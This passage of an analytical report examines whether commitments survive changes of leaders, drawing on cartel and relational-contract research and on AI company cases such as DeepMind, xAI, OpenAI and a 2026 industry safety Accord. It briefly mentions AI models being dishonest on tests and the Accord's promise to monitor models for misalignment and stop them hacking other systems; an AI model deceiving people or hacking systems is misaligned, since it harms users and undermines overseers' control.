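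Leaders can also build their own reputations. Lupton concludes in *Leaders, Perceptions, and Reputations for Resolve* that these depend mainly on what leaders say and do, and are hard to change once formed. According to RJISSF's *Roundtable 14 12*, a discussion of her later work, a country's existing reputation matters most early in a leader's tenure, when others know least about the leader. A new leader's first response to a disputed missile or radar might therefore matter more than the same response five years later.

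### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Outside the experiments, nobody assigns leaders or agreements at random. A lost war or an economic crisis can bring down a government and also make its commitments too expensive, so the agreement might have failed under the old leader too. Studies that don't account for this will exaggerate the effect of turnover. No dataset includes every shock, but researchers can allow for some of them. Work described by Old Dominion University, for example, finds that new leaders change their countries' UN votes across a wide range of international conditions.

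Governments may also avoid agreements that they expect the other side's next leader to break, which would bias the results in the other direction. The agreements that get signed would then be the ones most likely to survive a change of leader, and turnover would look less harmful than it is.

Agreements can also affect who stays in power. *Cooperative Autocracies* (2018) offers evidence that investment treaties help leaders, especially autocrats, stay in office by making their countries more attractive to investors. If successful agreements help keep leaders in power, turnover will tend to be more common where agreements are going badly, even if turnover does them no damage.

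Deaths in office are less open to this objection, because a leader's illness or assassination usually has little to do with the state of a treaty. In the Cold War cases, Kennedy, Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko died in office. Each time, the successor came from the same party and the main arms limits stayed in place. These are only four cases, but in each the leader changed while the coalition stayed the same, a comparison that most of the larger studies do not make.

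The biggest gap is that few datasets record whether leaders trusted each other. If one agreement in ten were personalised, and a change of leader doubled the hazard for those agreements but did not affect the rest, the average hazard would rise by only 10%. Leeds and Savun had 180 early endings in their data. With that many, and turnover affecting half the sample, a study could distinguish an increase from chance only if it were roughly a third or more. A new leader could therefore greatly damage personalised agreements without any of these studies detecting it.

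## What happens to deals between companies when managers leave

Research on companies comes closer to testing personal trust, because researchers can track the managers who handle a business relationship and see what happens when they leave. AI developers are companies too, so this evidence is closer to their situation than the history of arms control is.

Companies rely on many promises that no court would enforce. A *relational contract* is an informal deal that each side keeps because, as in the repeated game, it values future dealings more than the gain from cheating. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, add that the gain from cheating depends on which side owns which assets.

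Suppose a supplier makes a part that is worth 10 to its customer and 6 to anybody else. Without a deal, the two would split the difference and trade at 8. If the customer has informally promised to pay 9 for good work, it saves 1 by breaking its word. Now suppose the customer buys the supplier and promises its new employees a bonus of 9. The parts already belong to the customer, so it saves the whole 9 by refusing to pay. An acquisition can therefore make a promise harder to keep even if every manager stays in the same job. (Sometimes it helps. An independent supplier that had agreed to sell at 5 could hold out for 8, while an employee has nothing to withhold.)

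Gibbons and Henderson (2012) argue that companies often fail to copy a competitor's management practices, even when they know how those practices work, because the practices depend on relational contracts, which need both credibility and clarity. A promise is credible if the other side expects you to keep it, and clear if both sides mean the same thing by it. People can establish credibility fairly quickly, but clarity takes time because they discover what a promise covers only as new cases come up. To describe this, Gibbons borrows the economist Oliver Williamson's phrase for relational contracts, "deals that start when you sign them".

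A new chief executive may have good reason to keep an inherited deal and still break it by mistake. For example, two AI developers might agree to delay "major" training runs, and their leaders might settle over months of conversation that retraining an existing model doesn't count. A successor who has only the word "major" to go on might start a run that the other company considers a breach, or hold back from one that it would have accepted. Ford was in a similar position at Vladivostok when he had to ask Brezhnev what Nixon and Brezhnev had discussed.

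### When the people who handle a relationship leave

Many companies keep the same auditor for years, though most could change. To find out why, Seabright, Levinthal and Fichman (1992), in *Role of Individual Attachments in the Dissolution of Interorganizational Relationships*, compared companies that had changed auditors with companies that had not. They expected a client to leave when its needs no longer matched what the auditor offered, for example because it had outgrown a small firm. They also expected attachments between the people involved to hold the relationship together. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that such attachments help business relationships last.

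Advertising is a useful industry for studying the effect of departures because agencies and clients work closely together and managers move often. Joseph Broschak reported in 2004 that a client was more likely to leave its agency after the managers who handled the relationship had moved on. The evidence on top executives is weaker. Broschak and Davis-Blake, in *Do ties break from the changing of the guard?*, note that earlier research on advertising agencies had not found that losing top managers endangered client relationships. Broschak and Block (2014), in *With or Without You*, therefore treat executives separately from "exchange managers", who deal with the other company day to day. They also treat departures from the agency separately from departures at the client.

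If exchange managers matter more than executives, these deals resemble the INF inspections, where two diplomats who knew each other well may have done more for the treaty than any president after Reagan. But the advertising results don't prove that managers' departures cause the breakups. Managers sometimes follow a client to its new agency, and those who leave before the client may do so because they know it is about to go.

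Companies can also reduce their dependence on one person by putting different people in charge of the different lines of business they share. Two firms that do several kinds of business together are generally less likely to part, but if one executive manages all of it, his departure puts all of it at risk.

These studies assume that trust is held by individuals. Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998) tested whether it can also belong to a company, using data on 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers of electrical equipment. They measured a buyer's trust in its contact at the supplier separately from its trust in the supplier as a whole, since a purchasing manager might trust the salesman and still expect the supplier to deliver late. The two kinds of trust were related but distinct, and trust in the company had the stronger influence on conflict and performance.

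This is a good sign for agreements that have to outlast the people who made them, but the study looked at a single point in time and did not follow what happened after somebody left. Trust in a company may have grown out of years of dealing with one reliable person. If so, it could survive that person's departure for a while and then fade as successors made their own decisions.

### When a company changes hands

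In an acquisition, the new owners may replace managers because those managers would keep their promises. *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) begins with the unwritten promises a company makes to its workers and suppliers. Young employees may accept modest pay because they expect good wages and secure jobs later, and a supplier may buy special equipment because it expects years of orders. Once the workers and suppliers have done their part, the shareholders would gain by breaking the promises.

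Shareholders and employees both know this. Shleifer and Summers suggest that shareholders therefore hire managers who are known to keep their word and make them hard to dismiss, which persuades employees and suppliers to rely on the company. The buyer in a hostile takeover defeats this arrangement by appealing directly to the shareholders, replacing the managers and breaking the promises. The share price rises, but some or all of the increase is money taken from employees and suppliers.

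Their main example is the airline TWA, which the investor Carl Icahn took over in the mid-1980s. He won large wage concessions from its unions. Shleifer and Summers estimate that three unions lost about one and a half times the takeover premium, the amount Icahn paid shareholders above the earlier share price. But TWA also faced new low-cost competitors after the government deregulated air fares, so its old managers might have had to cut wages too.

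Shleifer then helped test the argument on a larger sample. In *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s*, Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) studied all 62 hostile contests of 1984–86 with a purchase price of at least $50 million. The target lost its independence in 50 of them. Layoffs were common, but the savings explained only a small part of the premiums. Much of the gain seems to have come from breaking up conglomerates and selling the pieces to companies already in the same business.

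So breaking promises was probably not the usual motive for a takeover, but buyers may still have broken them. A buyer who wants a company for its products may drop an inherited commitment that interferes with its plans. The evidence comes from hostile bids, whereas Google bought DeepMind with its founders' agreement. In a friendly sale, the departing owners can bargain for written guarantees, but they have little power to enforce them after the sale.

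A dominant shareholder may make a company's informal promises safer, since nobody can buy the company without his consent. Guedes and Brito (2004), in *Implicit Contracts and Dominant Shareholders*, argue that this type of ownership can be efficient where outsiders cannot accurately monitor a company's dealings with its stakeholders. A founder with voting control can likewise protect a promise from impatient investors, but only as long as he wants to keep it.

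### Cartels

A cartel is an agreement among competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up a market. It is the business deal closest in form to a voluntary pact among AI developers, because the members are rivals, each would gain by cheating, and no court will enforce the terms. Cartels are illegal in most countries and overcharge customers, so they are not a model for how companies should behave, but they can help explain what makes agreements among rivals stable.

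Many cartels last for years, although economists long expected them to collapse quickly. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. These figures are probably too high for cartels in general, because authorities may never notice one that falls apart within months. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Levenstein and Suslow's earlier review of many studies, put the average at about five years. Durations fell into two clusters, with many cartels breaking up within a year and many others lasting between five and ten.

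| Main reason the cartel ended | Average life (years) |
|---|---|
| A member confessed in return for amnesty | 10.3 |
| Investigators found it while pursuing another cartel | 8.8 |
| Other action by the authorities | 8.2 |
| Cheating by members | 7.7 |
| Growing competition from outsiders | 6.4 |

Authorities ended almost 80% of the 81 cartels, and only six ended mainly because of cheating. But a member can also defect by confessing, and one that no longer profits from the cartel has little to lose by doing so. Shell reported a cartel in candle wax and similar products to the European Commission in March 2005, a month after the members had met at a Hamburg hotel and failed to agree on prices.

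#### What kept cartels together

Unlike players using a grim trigger, many of the stable cartels tolerated a little cheating, and a third had rules for putting it right. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that ended the year well above its sales quota had to buy vitamins from the others to make up their shortfall. Cartels with such rules were significantly less likely to collapse on their own. Cartels that punished members were more likely to collapse, probably because punishment was a symptom of deeper disagreements about how to share the market.

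Outside organisations also helped. Trade associations were active in 31% of the cartels and made them less prone to internal collapse, although they also left a paper trail for investigators. In the European cartonboard industry, most of the main producers regularly sent figures on orders, output and sales to Fides, a Zurich firm that combined them and reported the totals. A new manager at one of these companies could see how the market was developing without knowing his competitors personally.

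Personal contact still mattered. The members of all 81 cartels met face to face, even after email had made it unnecessary, and Levenstein and Suslow consider trust important to stability, though they could not measure it. *On the sociology of cartels* (Haucap and Heldman, 2023) examined the 158 individuals who took part in 15 German cartels. These people were very similar to one another and often relied on networks that predated the cartel.

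A cartel was much more likely to break up when one member earned too little to pay the interest on its debts, as repeated-game models predict if a desperate company cares less about the future. The number of members made no difference, even though the models imply that larger groups are more fragile. Perhaps large groups form cartels only where something else, such as a strong trade association, makes cooperation easy.

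#### Do cartels survive new chief executives?

Levenstein and Suslow did not test the effect of changes in management, but a rough calculation suggests that a chief executive's departure doesn't always end a cartel. Their average cartel had about seven members. In a large sample of American companies in *CEO Overconfidence and Collusion* (Giebel, Marvão and colleagues, 2026), about 15% changed chief executive each year. At that rate, seven companies have only a 32% chance of all keeping their chief executives for a year. If a single departure always ended a cartel, about one in ten would last two years. Even with half as much turnover, only about 2% would reach seven years, the actual median.

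Most of these cartels must therefore have survived several successions. One reason may be that each new chief executive inherited a cartel that managers were already running day to day. According to *What Determines Cartel Success?*, successful cartels often developed a hierarchy in which executives set policy while managers below them did the monitoring and most of the negotiating.

Giebel and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They matched American cartel convictions with data on nearly 3,000 listed companies, 76 of which had been in a cartel. They focused mainly on overconfident chief executives, whom they identified as those who habitually held valuable stock options until the last year before expiry. Such people may also overestimate their ability to hide a conspiracy. Cartels with at least one overconfident chief executive lasted about ten years on average, compared with just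 under eight for the others, although the gap shrinks after accounting for other differences between the companies.

The table shows how much a colluding company's chance of still being in a cartel the following year would change if its chief executive left, based on their estimates.

| Departing chief executive | Left voluntarily | Forced out |
|---|---|---|
| Not overconfident | +11 percentage points | +10 percentage points |
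| Overconfident | −1 percentage point | −78 percentage points |

Ordinary successions did not visibly weaken these cartels. (The increases in the top row are odd and may result from the small number of colluding companies.) But forcing out an overconfident chief executive was associated with an almost complete end to collusion.

Giebel and colleagues take this as a sign that the individual had been sustaining the cartel. But the discovery of a cartel can both end the collusion and get the chief executive fired. Marvão and Spagnolo (2025), in *CEO Turnover and Shareholder Awareness in Cartel Cases*, found that companies fired 30% of the chief executives whom the US Justice Department indicted in cartel cases between 1985 and 2011. In European cases, companies explicitly fired only 4% of chief executives for collusion. Giebel and colleagues also write that a forced exit had the strongest effect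 when the successor was not overconfident, but their estimates show almost no change in those cases. The result for forced exits is therefore weak evidence that a cartel depends on its leaders.

Colluding companies may also avoid the problem by keeping the same people. Artiga González, Schmid and Yermack (2013), in *Smokescreen*, studied 218 companies accused of price fixing and found that they had unusually low turnover of chief executives, tended to promote from within and rarely changed auditors. The companies were probably trying to keep a secret, and high profits may have made their leaders' jobs safer. Promoting from within would also help with clarity, because an insider is more likely to understand what the members have agreed to.

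### Which findings apply to AI developers

Cartels are the closest comparison for a pact among a few large AI developers, but they probably make such a pact look more durable than it would be. Cartel members earn more every year from higher prices. A pact to slow AI development would cost its members revenue, at least at first, in return for safety that also benefits companies outside it. Cheating would also be more dangerous. A vitamin producer that sells more than its share can make up for it by buying from its rivals in December, but a developer that secretly trains a much stronger model may gain a lead that nobody can reverse. Companies that agree to restrict what they produce also risk breaking the same competition laws that ended most of the cartels.

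The value of routine seems likely to carry over to AI pacts. The cartels that lasted went through many successions, and they had ways to share data and correct small breaches without a chief executive's attention. An AI developer running out of money would also be an unreliable partner whoever led it, just as a cartel member was when it could not pay its interest.

The advertising studies are less useful for predicting whether a pact would break up. A client that loses its favourite contact can hire another agency, but a developer that distrusts Google's new management cannot replace Google with another rival of the same size. If a trusted person left, the pact might therefore remain formally intact while the remaining members became less willing to share information. The studies are more useful as a warning against relying on a single contact at each company.

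The largest gap in this research is the lack of evidence about founders. Founders tend to stay longer than hired managers, so a pact among them would face fewer successions, but each one might matter more if rivals had trusted the founder rather than the company. Giebel and colleagues found that founder-led companies were less likely to be in a cartel, but founders account for only 2.4% of their observations, too few to show whether a deal among rivals survives a founder's departure.

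## What became of founders' promises at AI companies

Founders made many of the early promises about how AI companies would behave, and several of those companies have since changed owners, boards or chief executives. These cases help fill the gap in the cartel studies, which include too few founders. They are an imperfect match because the founders mostly made their promises to the public, a business partner or each other, and seldom to a rival.

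### DeepMind under Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. They got Google to promise that it would not let anyone use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and that it would set up an ethics board to oversee the technology's use.

The two sides put at least some of this in writing but kept it private. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that they had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that gave the board ultimate control over any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind built. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

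The ethics board did very little. Google never named its members. Journalists have since described a single meeting, held in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk attended, and a few months later he helped found OpenAI, a rival laboratory.

DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking more independence. They proposed legal structures resembling a nonprofit's, so that no single company would control AGI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. By then the founders had little to bargain with. They could have turned Google down before the sale, but afterwards Google owned the laboratory and paid its bills, much like the customer who buys its supplier in Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's theory. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its accounts for that year show that Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of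 DeepMind's debt.

The fate of the promise about military use is less clear. In 2018 Sundar Pichai published principles that ruled out work on weapons across Google. The company dropped that ban in February 2025. Hassabis, who had asked for a ban on military use eleven years earlier, co-signed the post that explained the new principles and argued that democracies should lead in AI. He may have changed his mind, or decided that he could not win the argument inside Google.

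DeepMind's promises about medical data held up better where someone outside Google could refuse. In 2016 DeepMind said it would never link British hospital patients' data to Google accounts or products, and appointed a panel of independent reviewers. The panel was disbanded when Google took over the health team two years later. But the hospitals controlled the data under their own contracts, and Google needed their agreement to take over those contracts. Most hospitals agreed, but the one in Yeovil did not.

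The ethics board had faded before any of the three founders left, so turnover cannot explain its decline. The change of owner is a better explanation, though the board might have faded anyway, since its main purpose was to control a technology that DeepMind had not yet built.

### xAI and SpaceX

Musk founded another AI company, xAI, in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised governments that they would each publish a framework for handling severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. The pledge was voluntary and included no penalty for breaking it.

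xAI published a draft on the day the next summit opened and said it would finish the document within three months. It missed that deadline by about three months. The version it published in August 2025 did contain numerical limits, but some were lenient. One allowed xAI to release a model as long as it was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test.

xAI had also begun as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to some public benefit as well as profit. By May 2024 it had given up that status without announcing it. Musk had first sued OpenAI about ten weeks earlier for abandoning its founding purpose.

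SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Within about ten days, two more co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, had resigned, leaving six of the original twelve. The merger did not by itself cancel xAI's safety framework, but outsiders had no contract they could enforce against SpaceX.

It is unclear who must now keep xAI's promises. A company that becomes a subsidiary normally keeps its contracts and lawsuits, and xAI was still going to court under its own name in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No comparable rule determines whether a buyer must keep a pledge made at a summit. A California law, in force since January 2026, is a safer protection because it applies to whichever company trains the models. It requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and follow it.

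The merger is also a weak test of a change of control. Musk ran both companies, so it cannot show how a buyer with no part in the original promises would have treated them. xAI missed the deadline and lost its benefit status before the merger, while Musk was in charge and under no pressure from a new owner.

### OpenAI's five days without Altman

OpenAI's most valuable promises to another company were in its contracts with Microsoft. The judge in Musk's lawsuit set out their terms in a January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw reproduces as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

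| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive in return |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 |

Microsoft also agreed to build supercomputers for OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. In exchange, it received rights to sell products based on OpenAI's models. Microsoft signed these contracts with OpenAI's nonprofit and its subsidiaries, not with Sam Altman, the chief executive.

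On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Microsoft had invested or promised $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Within three days Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company remained committed to OpenAI and was hiring Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him. Altman returned to his job within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

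The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the board was meant to hold OpenAI to its mission but lost to commercial interests. That is fair, although many employees also seem to have been loyal to Altman or angry that the board would not explain itself.

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI would have remained legally binding after Altman's departure, but if the staff had left with him, OpenAI would have had almost no one to carry them out. An agreement between institutions can therefore depend on a person it never mentions, because the people who do the work may leave with that person.

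#### The partnership afterwards

Microsoft took a non-voting seat on OpenAI's new board and gave it up in July 2024. It also reduced its dependence on OpenAI by hiring Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, in March 2024 to run its own consumer AI business. In January 2025 it stopped being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of new computing capacity, keeping only a right of first refusal.

The crisis probably was not the main cause of this loosening, though it may have encouraged it. OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build. The two companies had also been discussing a new structure before the crisis. According to FindLaw, Altman shared plans with Microsoft in February 2022 that were meant, among other things, to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

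Microsoft also stayed with OpenAI. It invested another $750 million in late 2024, and in October 2025 it exchanged its capped profit rights for a stake of about 27% in the reorganised company. The two companies renegotiated a deal that both still needed, as Labour renegotiated Britain's terms of European membership in 1974.

#### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's promise to its safety researchers had weaker backing. In July 2023 it announced a team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. The promise appeared in a blog post that gave no schedule and no way for outsiders to check it.

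Four months later Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, then changed his mind and called for Altman's return. Sutskever lost his board seat, and he and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power. Former colleagues told reporters that OpenAI had never given the team its 20% and had repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work and left for Anthropic less than three months later.

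US senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it would honour the pledge. The company answered that it had never meant the computing power for that team alone. Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

Altman's version could be more generous than the original or much less so. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its total every year. The original pledge would have set aside 20 units, which would be only 2.5% of the total by July 2026. Altman's version, a fifth of the total, would then be 160 units. But "safety efforts" can include filters and tests that a company needs to sell its products, while the original pledge was for research on a problem that had not yet arrived. Gibbons and Henderson describe this problem of clarity, which was harder to resolve because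 the people who best knew what the promise had meant were no longer there to insist on it.

If the former colleagues were right, however, OpenAI was already failing to keep the pledge while Sutskever and Leike worked there. Their departure left the pledge without its defenders and made the failure public. As written, the pledge runs until July 2027.

### Musk, Altman and the founding of OpenAI

The dispute between Musk and Altman is the best documented of these cases because it produced thousands of pages of evidence. They founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 with Greg Brockman, Sutskever and others, and became its co-chairs. The founders wrote that its technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would seek to open-source it, and that OpenAI would not be organised for private gain.

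Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. He later said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it stay open source. No single signed agreement between him and OpenAI set out these conditions. He gave the money through intermediaries, under terms that ended his control over it. In its motion to end his lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) argued that he therefore had no right to sue over how it used the money.

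#### How the relationship soured

In 2017 the founders began to doubt that donations could pay for AGI. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would fund it as a "cash cow", while the others leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. That September Musk told them to commit to the nonprofit or do something on their own, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

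Brockman gave Musk a similar assurance. In private notes that November, he wrote that he and his colleagues could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched to a benefit corporation three months later "then it was a lie". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as a sign that Brockman meant to deceive Musk. (At that stage of the case she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk.)

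Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Altman sent him the outline of a for-profit subsidiary that August and a draft announcement the following March, and Musk answered neither. OpenAI created the subsidiary in March 2019 and moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into it. According to FindLaw, the evidence does not suggest that Altman told Musk about the transfer.

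#### What the jury decided

Musk filed the suit in August 2024. The following March, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion into a for-profit company but agreed to an early trial. According to Fortune (2025), the case depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a stated purpose. The judge indicated she would be inclined to stop the conversion if they had.

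Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial began in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. His remaining claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Microsoft faced only a claim that it had helped with the breach, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). Musk wanted around $130 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

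On 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his suit too late. California allows three years for a charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, Tom's Hardware reports, so his claims had to rest on events after August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The Decoder (2026) points out that the verdict form shows answers only to questions about timing, so the jurors never decided whether OpenAI had made Musk a binding promise or broken one.

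Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). xAI filed an appeal in July in a separate case about trade secrets.

Musk explained the delay by saying that he had believed Altman's reassurances and did not discover the full extent of the change until 2023. That was harder to accept because he had written publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". But if his account is true, personal trust led him first to rely on emails when he could have asked for a contract, and then to wait until the time limit for suing had passed. A promise based on personal trust is especially hard to enforce when it is broken gradually over several years, because no single step makes it clear that it is time to sue.

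State officials probably did more than Musk to preserve part of the founding arrangement. According to the University of Western Australia, OpenAI had to negotiate for almost a year with the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it could reorganise in October 2025. Under the deal they accepted, a nonprofit foundation still appoints the company's directors, although by 2026 the foundation owned less than a quarter of the shares. OpenAI has kept its promise of openness less well. It released two models with downloadable weights in 2025 but keeps its strongest models closed.

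### Hassabis hands over DeepMind

The leadership change at Google DeepMind in August 2026 was voluntary and gradual. Pichai and Hassabis told staff on 5 August that Hassabis would become chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, and the company published their notes as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). According to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), Hassabis wrote that AGI was "close at hand" and that leaving daily operations would let him concentrate on its broader development. Nolan describes the change as formalising a shift that had already begun.

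Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis, had been at DeepMind since 2012 and was its chief technology officer. He knew how its managers had interpreted their safety rules, so he is less likely than an outsider to break one by mistake. But he became a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, not chief executive as Hassabis had been. A rival seeking a promise from DeepMind would now have more reason to ask Pichai for it.

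Most of the laboratory's public commitments had been Google's anyway.

| Commitment | Who made it | Who can act on it after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No military use of DeepMind's technology (2014) | Google, to DeepMind's founders | Google, which dropped its own published ban on weapons work in 2025 |
| Pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons (2018) | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman personally, and DeepMind | Each signatory, and Kavukcuoglu for DeepMind |
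| Statement that AI could cause human extinction (2023) | Hassabis personally, among many others | Nobody, since it promised no action |
| Safety commitments to the White House (2023) and at Seoul (2024) | Google | Pichai |
| Frontier Safety Framework, which sets danger thresholds for new models (2024) | Google DeepMind | Kavukcuoglu, under Pichai |
| Support for a pause in AI development if every company and country joined (January 2026) | Hassabis personally, in an interview | Hassabis can argue for it but does not run the laboratory |

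The same person therefore remained responsible for Google's formal commitments after the change of leader. Hassabis's conditional support for a pause is much more vulnerable to the change, because it was never company policy and Kavukcuoglu has no duty to agree with it. Hassabis still has influence as chair, but he no longer decides when a model is ready.

Kavukcuoglu also took over at a time when it was tempting to cut corners. Nolan reports that Google's next flagship model was months late and that senior researchers had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day to start a company. He said that outside a public company, his team could make decisions that were not in its purest financial interest. If he is right about the pressures inside Google, any head of DeepMind would face them, including Hassabis.

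Four months is too short to judge the handover. It is also a mild test, since an insider took over, Pichai stayed and Hassabis did not leave the company. In that respect it resembles the Soviet successions after Brezhnev more than Carter's defeat by Reagan.

### How much a few famous cases can show

In most of these cases the promise had begun to weaken before the person behind it left. DeepMind's ethics board faded under the company's founders, xAI missed its deadline under Musk, and OpenAI's safety team was reportedly short of computing power under Sutskever and Leike. Money is a simpler explanation than turnover, because each company was spending heavily to keep up with its rivals. But there are only a handful of cases, and nobody knows how the promises would have fared if ownership and leadership had not changed.

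They are also famous largely because something went wrong. Suppose companies break 20% of their promises, and the public hears about 90% of the broken ones but only 10% of the kept ones. About 69% of the promises the public hears about would then be broken.

The court record in Musk's lawsuit includes a promise that attracted little notice. When he resigned from OpenAI's board in 2018, he agreed to keep donating. He had lost the argument over its structure and suspected that the others had tricked him, but he still paid nearly $10 million more towards its office rent, until September 2020.

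## Could the 2026 agreements among AI companies survive a change of leaders?

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies made two sets of promises about safety. On the 12th Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and three of his rivals publicly agreed. On the 29th six companies signed the Accord, which covers controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. A new chief executive would inherit very little from the promises of the 12th and somewhat more from the Accord.

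### Four leaders call for pacing

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, in step with rival developers. Dario Amodei argued for it in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published at 10 a.m. on a Saturday. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the responses that day. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct, although the details "need working through".

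The four men had not agreed on a rate of progress, a starting date or a way to verify compliance. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in the first half of the same month, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, and nobody could have said whether the release was consistent with pacing. The statements were as open to conflicting readings as the Basic Principles of 1972.

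The statements also depended heavily on the people who made them. A social media post commits its author to an opinion that a successor has no duty to share. Hassabis had already handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind. Altman had hinted at something firmer the day before, when an interviewer asked why he did not sit down with the other three and make a plan. "I think that will happen," he said, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). But none of the deadlines the companies set themselves in December concerned pace.

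In one specific pledge, Amodei's essay said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with offices, access badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Each company could carry out this promise alone, and both had announced arrangements by mid-November. The promise that required them to act together remained undefined.

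### The Accord and its deadlines

Mark Zuckerberg did not join the call for pacing. On 16 September he said it was up to each company to make its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The following week he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Their conversation gave Zuckerberg the idea for an industry pledge, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg sent round a draft and that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, helped gather support for it.

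The Accord is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's. Its signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Six executives signed it alongside President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. All except Pichai helped found the company they signed for. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but their companies did not sign.

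The companies gave no dates in September. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on the deadlines below, which Stan takes from a White House statement.

| Layer of control | What each company promised in September | What it added in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
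| Internal checking team | Make sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Nobody could clearly break the Accord before 31 December 2026, so its first nine weeks provide almost no evidence of its durability. Some of its requirements also lack firm deadlines. A company only has to "aim" to hold the committee meeting, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

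The signatories and their allies already disagreed about what the Accord was for. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start. According to Basu, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated its goal as already achieved. A successor could adopt either view in good faith.

### How a successor's lawyer would read it

The executives signed the Accord personally, but they wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The commitment therefore seems to belong to the company and to stay with it when the signatory leaves.

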